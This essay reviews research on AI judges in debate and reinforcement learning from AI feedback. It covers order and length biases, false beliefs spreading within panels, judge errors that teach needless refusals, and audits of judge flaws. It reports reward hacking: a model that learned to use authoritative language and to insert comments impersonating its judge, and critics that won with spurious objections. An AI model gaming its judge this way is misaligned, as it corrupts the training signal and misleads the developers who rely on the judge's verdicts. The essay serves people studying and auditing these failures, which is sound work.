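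In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. Among AI judges with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

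Gemma may have lost track of the question, so its result doesn't necessarily mean that the false side argued better. Carro and colleagues used each debate in both orders, so a judge that ignored the arguments would be right about half the time.

### When the wrong side is more convincing

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges a false belief in their instructions before the debate. The setup resembles a 1972 experiment in which students expected a defendant to be guilty, and hearing two opposing sides reduced the effect of that expectation. For some models, the debate increased the effect instead. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debate to 5.6% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models may have treated the false belief as an order to follow, which the students had no reason to do.

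False views could also spread within a panel. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone held the correct view abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the false view. When the three judges were different models, the rates were 18.7% for the correct view and 25.8% for the false one. This reversal could be chance, but it was much clearer on panels of seven.

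Style can also sway people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the detective-story experiment in which the first speaker had a large advantage, also tested four persuasive techniques: jargon, logical fallacies, extra length and an early claim that framed the later evidence. Rewriting one side's speeches to use one of these techniques shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. None of the four had a significant effect on its own.

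The average may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. Only 30% of the participants who saw a rewritten debate identified which side had changed its style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. A warning might therefore help, but the participants who noticed the change may already have been reading more carefully.

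### Speaking first and speaking last

Studies of debate differ on which position helps. People favoured the first speaker in the detective stories. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges could favour whoever spoke second. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates with simultaneous and alternating turns, but their AI judges often favoured one position, and more strongly in debates than when answering alone.

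Speaking order can matter even without a judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models of unequal ability discussed a question and decided by majority. When the strongest model spoke first rather than last, it had much more influence on the group, and the group's answers were more accurate.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Developers use reinforcement learning from AI feedback to train models on tasks such as summarising long documents, where no program can check the result. A model writes several answers to each question, and an AI judge compares them or scores them one by one. Software then adjusts the model to produce more answers like those the judge rated highly and fewer like those it rated poorly. The cycle repeats with new answers.

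*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score for an answer as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

When an AI judge's verdicts are used to train another model, much of the noise in them cancels out over many verdicts, but the bias remains. The trained model can then earn a higher score by exploiting that bias instead of improving its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

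Suppose an AI judge compares two equally good answers from a model, one long and one short, and picks the long one 55% of the time. In a legal dispute, the same bias would give the party with the longer submission a 55% chance of winning a case that should be even.

In training, a win earns 1 and a loss 0. Against a short answer, a long one earns 0.55 on average and another short one earns 0.50. Against a long answer, the figures are 0.50 and 0.45. A long answer therefore always earns 0.05 more. In a simple model of training, each round adds that difference to the log-odds that the model writes a long answer:

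new log-odds = old log-odds + 0.05.

Raising the share of long answers from 10% to 90% means raising the log-odds from about −2.2 to 2.2, which takes 88 rounds. If the judge picked the long answer only 51% of the time, the model would still reach 90%, but it would take 440 rounds. Real training is more complicated, partly because developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which can stop the drift early.

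Both AI and human judges prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations, measured a 17.3% bias towards longer responses in AI judges and 12.9% in people. Replacing the AI judge with a person would therefore reduce this bias but not remove it.

### Twelve verdicts about capital cities

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced how a judge's mistakes on a narrow topic affected the model it trained. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using another small model as the judge. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly named the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Republic, twelve times, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers.

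After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known before, though none of them had appeared in the training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct for the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance accepted only answers above 98%. They then tested a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as an answer key would, and changed only its verdicts on the twelve capitals. Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

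Isolated mistakes did much less harm. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the trained model usually memorised it for that question alone, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Preferences about form did carry over, and in all eight runs a judge that rewarded long answers produced a model that wrote longer answers to new questions. A random error and a consistent bias can harm a litigant equally, but a consistent bias is far more dangerous in training.

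### Training with an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could protect a judge during training. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the basic version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes.

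As training went on, the reward rose while the solutions became less accurate. The model learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments also became superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned the share of the votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it with an answer key. Accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more in practice than the two-point gain because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

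The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every debate by writing more. Even with a limit, it learned to quibble about the wording of problems, despite being instructed to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Self-play had looked promising in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also trained debaters against copies of themselves.

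The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when the judge scored solutions one at a time.

### Court safeguards that carry over

Running a judge in both orders is also easy when it oversees other AI systems. Khan and colleagues judged every debate twice, reversing the order the second time. In training, unlike in arbitration, the developer can record a tie when the two verdicts disagree.

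Showing a judge the answers in random order may be enough for training, but not for a litigant with a single case. A model in training writes thousands of answers and doesn't control where they appear, so a random order adds noise but gives the model no position to exploit. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests support this, since using both orders didn't make judges significantly more accurate than using a random order. Neither random order nor using both orders works when a critic has to respond to a finished solution, because the critic must come second, and a judge that favours the last speaker would always favour the critic.

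Hiding who wrote an answer helps keep a judge impartial when it compares different companies' models. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its ability suggested, and thought the judges might be favoring models from their own family. In training, the same model usually writes all the competing answers, so hiding the author makes no difference. A judge that prefers familiar wording would still reward the answer most like its own writing, and the trained model could gradually adopt that style.

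Equal length is essential in debates, but a critic limited to 150 words may not be able to explain a subtle error. Equal length is harder to require when a model answers ordinary questions, since some need longer answers than others. A developer could compare only answers of similar length, which would stop the judge from rewarding length directly.

The evidence for a right of reply is mixed. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, letting the solver answer the critic made a weakened judge more reliable but made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from further rounds after the first criticism. In AI oversight, letting a critic object matters more than letting the solver reply, at least on problems whose solutions a judge can check.

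Assigning judges at random prevents a model from learning one judge's habits, but biases that the judges share limit its value, as they do in arbitration. Yue and Vance found that judges from four companies tended to reject the same correct answers. Even with a majority vote of five judges, the trained models still refused to answer about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

Drawing a different judge for each answer might not help much either. In another test with a strict grader, Llama refused 31% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 85% when it rejected four. If only a third of the judges shared the doubt, randomly drawn judges would still reject about four of the twelve answers.

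Yue and Vance got better results without a judge. They rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its samples had agreed on before training. The trained model scored almost as well on new questions as a model trained with an answer key, and it kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. This method suits short factual questions, where samples can match exactly, but not essays or legal arguments.

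### Safeguards that need someone to complain

Many court safeguards depend on a party noticing a problem and objecting. The café owner can correct the AI Arbitrator's summary, challenge the arbitrator or ask a court to annul the award. In training, the losing answer is discarded and there is no losing party to object. A bad verdict instead harms later users, such as someone who asks for the capital of Yugoslavia and gets "I don't know". They cannot know that a judge's verdict months earlier was the cause.

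An AI debater in training objects to its opponent's arguments, but it has no reason to report a bias in the judge. If the judge favors long speeches, both debaters get more reward by writing long speeches than by reporting the bias. The developer therefore needs people who can challenge the judge in the debaters' place, by rerunning a sample of verdicts and stopping the training if they find a consistent bias.

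People can test an AI judge on cases with known answers, which are much easier to find in mathematics and programming than in law. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking two things before using a critic, namely whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. But developers most need AI judges for tasks without known answers, and a judge that passes a test on mathematics may still be biased when judging summaries.

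The audit has to examine the model as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, estimated how quickly a model would discover each flaw in a judge:

exposure = how often the model produces the faulty answer × how often the judge accepts it.

A flaw's exposure is the rate at which the judge accepts a faulty answer multiplied by the rate at which the model writes it. Suppose a judge accepts one kind of empty answer 60% of the time, but the model writes it once in 1,000 attempts. The judge accepts another kind 20% of the time, and the model writes it once in 100. The second kind has more than three times the exposure (0.0020 compared with 0.0006), so the model should learn to exploit it first, even though the judge accepts the first kind more often. In the 12 main runs where a small model learned to exploit its judge, exposure correctly identified the flaw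 the model exploited first every time, while the judge's error rate did so in six. Lyu and colleagues had taught the model to produce the faulty answers occasionally so that it would find the flaws within a short experiment.

Auditors should test the model before training and again during it, because its behavior changes as it trains. In some of these runs, a second flaw later replaced the first. Auditors should also break down the results by type of question, because overall accuracy can hide a problem, as it did with the former capitals.
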